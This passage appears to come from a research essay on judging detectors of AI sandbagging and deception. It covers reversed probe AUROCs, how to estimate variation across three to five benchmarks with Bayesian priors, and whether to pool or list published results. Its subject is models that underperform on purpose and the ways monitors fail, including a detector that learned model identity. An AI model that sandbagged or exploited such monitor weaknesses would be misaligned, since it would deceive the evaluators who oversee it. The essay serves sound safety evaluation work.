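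A similar reversal occurs in detectors of machine-written text. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) describes features that point to machine authorship in general writing but to human authorship in personalised writing. Detectors that relied on these features got worse when moved from general to personalised writing, and one that relied on them in the opposite direction improved. This shows that a feature can point in opposite directions in different kinds of writing, but not that this caused the reversal in the sandbagging data.

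A reversal can also be arbitrary. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested a probe for a different problem, in which a language model contradicts a text while summarising it as separate claims. Randomly chosen directions in the activations had AUROCs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Each direction gives a stable score when the test is repeated, so a small standard error does not show that the probe has learned anything relevant. If each of the five role-play probes independently had an even chance of reversing, all five would reverse one time in 32 (own calculation). But the probes share their training and test data, so they might well reverse together, and the true probability could be much higher.

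Flipping the scores would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.727 and 0.843. But on a new dataset, such as insider trading, the original direction may be correct, and an evaluator can find out only by checking the ranking against known labels.

A few labels would be enough to tell whether a probe needs flipping. With ten honest and ten deceptive replies, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 after flipping would show the correct direction more than 99% of the time (own calculation). But an auditor testing whether a model sandbags doesn't have ten confirmed examples of sandbagging. An auditor who did could train a new probe on them instead. In the transfer test, training on examples of the right kind worked far better than flipping.

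Evaluators therefore need a rule for reporting reversals. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) classes an AUROC interval entirely below 0.5 as "near chance", which can count as a failure to transfer. A reversal should count as a failure because users cannot exploit it without labels, but "near chance" understates the problem. If reviewers read only the most suspicious 10% of replies, a random detector would find about 10% of the deceptive ones, while a reversed detector would find fewer.

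### Estimating τ from three to five benchmarks

Even when researchers test one detector on several separate datasets, they may know the average fairly well but not τ. The table assumes an average AUROC of 0.85, an estimated τ of 0.5 on the logit scale and negligible sampling error (own calculations).

| Benchmarks | 95% confidence interval for τ | t multiplier | 95% prediction interval for AUROC |
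|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26–3.1 | 12.7 | 0.00–1.00 |
| 4 | 0.28–1.9 | 4.3 | 0.34–0.98 |
| 5 | 0.30–1.4 | 3.2 | 0.50–0.97 |
| 10 | 0.34–0.91 | 2.3 | 0.63–0.95 |

With three benchmarks, we can't distinguish a fairly consistent detector from one whose AUROC could be almost anything. The t multiplier is therefore 12.7, and the resulting prediction interval is too wide to rule out any AUROC. Adding a fourth benchmark cuts the multiplier by two-thirds, which narrows the interval more than going from four benchmarks to ten.

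With few benchmarks, the estimate of τ can also be zero even when performance really varies. Suppose real variation and sampling error are equally large, so the true I² is 50%. With three equally precise benchmarks, Cochran's Q would fall below 2 about 39% of the time, and the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² would then be zero (own calculation). An evaluator who took that estimate at face value would wrongly report that the detector's performance doesn't vary across benchmarks.

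### Adding a prior for τ

Bayesian meta-analysis adds information from outside the data. The analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for τ that reflects which values are plausible before seeing the results. Bayes' rule then combines it with the scores:

p(τ | scores) ∝ p(τ) × p(scores | τ)

The left side is the posterior, the updated distribution for τ. To forecast performance on a new benchmark, a computer averages the predictive distributions for all possible values of τ, weighting each by the posterior probability of that τ. The calculation works even with two benchmarks, and very large values of τ no longer dominate the interval if the prior makes them unlikely.

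*On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) gives advice for meta-analyses of two to five studies. A "weakly informative" prior excludes absurd values of τ but leaves a broad range of plausible ones. The paper focuses on the half-normal distribution, which is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. Under this prior, small values of τ are about equally likely and large ones are increasingly unlikely. The distribution's scale sets how quickly the probability falls.

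They suggest choosing the prior's scale by working out the range of results it implies. For a detector with an average AUROC of 0.80, a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 implies that 95% of true AUROCs should fall between 0.57 and 0.92. With scale 1.0, the range is 0.31 to 0.97 (own calculations from their figures on the logit scale).

The role-play probe of Yoo and Skapars is an example with three results. Its AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging, 0.706 on one insider-trading dataset and 0.874 on another. My calculations below assume that the datasets are as large as in the August transfer test, with both insider-trading sets the same size, and use a flat prior for the average. The first row uses the REML estimate of τ, and the other two give the posterior median.

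| Method | τ | 95% prediction interval | Chance of AUROC below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.74 | 0.00–1.00 | 22% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.35–0.94 | 9% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.21–0.97 | 14% |

Either prior narrows the interval from one that covers every possible score to one a developer could use. Under both priors, the detector could realistically perform at chance on the next dataset, even though all three published results are above 0.5. The lower limit depends heavily on the choice of prior because three scores are too few to determine τ.

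Results for other detectors favour the wider prior. τ was 1.25 for the judge in the lie-detection competition and 0.69 for EleutherAI's text-based detector. A prior with scale 0.5 gives a 1% chance that τ is at least 1.25, compared with 21% for scale 1.0 (own calculations). Röver and colleagues find that the narrower prior roughly matches past medical meta-analyses of odds ratios, but detector performance appears to vary more than the effects of medical treatments. Röver and colleagues also consider overestimating τ less harmful than underestimating it in most cases.

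Neither prior corrects for the choice of datasets. The two insider-trading datasets come from the same study and have closely related scenarios, so the probe has arguably had only two independent tests. The calculation also excludes the reversed result of 0.157, because it came from a different version of the probe. A developer who didn't know which version they would get should expect a wider range than either interval gives.

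### A list or an interval

Medical researchers face the same choice when they have very few trials. *Combination therapy of varenicline with nicotine replacement therapy*, a meta-analysis of three smoking-cessation trials, lists three options: report the results separately, pool them under the common-effect model to describe only those trials, or use a Bayesian model with outside information about the variance. The meta-analysis uses the common-effect model, which is hard to defend for detectors because their common-effect average can change drastically with the scale.

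Listing the results adds no assumptions and keeps details that pooling removes, such as which results share a dataset. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), accepts that a simple narrative account of strengths and limitations can suit a small body of evidence better than a formal procedure. An interval based on three results and a prior may look more scientific than it is, particularly if someone quotes it without the prior.

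The case for an interval is that readers will generalise from a list of results anyway, often badly. The smoking study warns of "vote counting", which means counting the results on each side. Someone doing this would see three successes out of three for Yoo and Skapars's probe, and five failures out of five in the transfer test, which used only one dataset. With a Bayesian interval, the assumptions are at least explicit, and anyone who disagrees with the prior can substitute another.

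The better choice depends on whether the results are repeated tests of one detector. If they are, and they come from at least three separate datasets, an evaluator should publish the individual scores together with intervals under two priors chosen in advance. If the two intervals lead to different decisions, the developer needs more datasets before relying on the detector.

The published sandbagging results do not meet that condition. They come from different detectors and use different measures, so even a well-chosen prior could not make their average meaningful. Another reason for caution is that the text-based detector in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the test compared text from the same model.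 Listing the results separately leaves room to note this problem next to the result.

| Test | Source of the sandbagging cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, trial | two trained models | one caught, no false alarms |
| Auditing game, final | two trained models with the same base model | one caught, two of three harmless models still under suspicion |
| METR, best judge model | one prompted model | AUROC 0.91 |
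| Lin and colleagues, text-based detector | mixed-model and same-model comparisons | recall 89% and 2% |
| Role-play probes, August 2026 | Apollo's sandbagging dataset | AUROC 0.157–0.273 in five subject models |
| Yoo and Skapars, role-play probe | Apollo's sandbagging dataset | AUROC 0.606 |

The last two rows share a dataset, and the first two share a research team. Pooling would be worthwhile only if several groups independently built sandbagging models, using different methods and base models, and then ran the same fixed detector on all of them.
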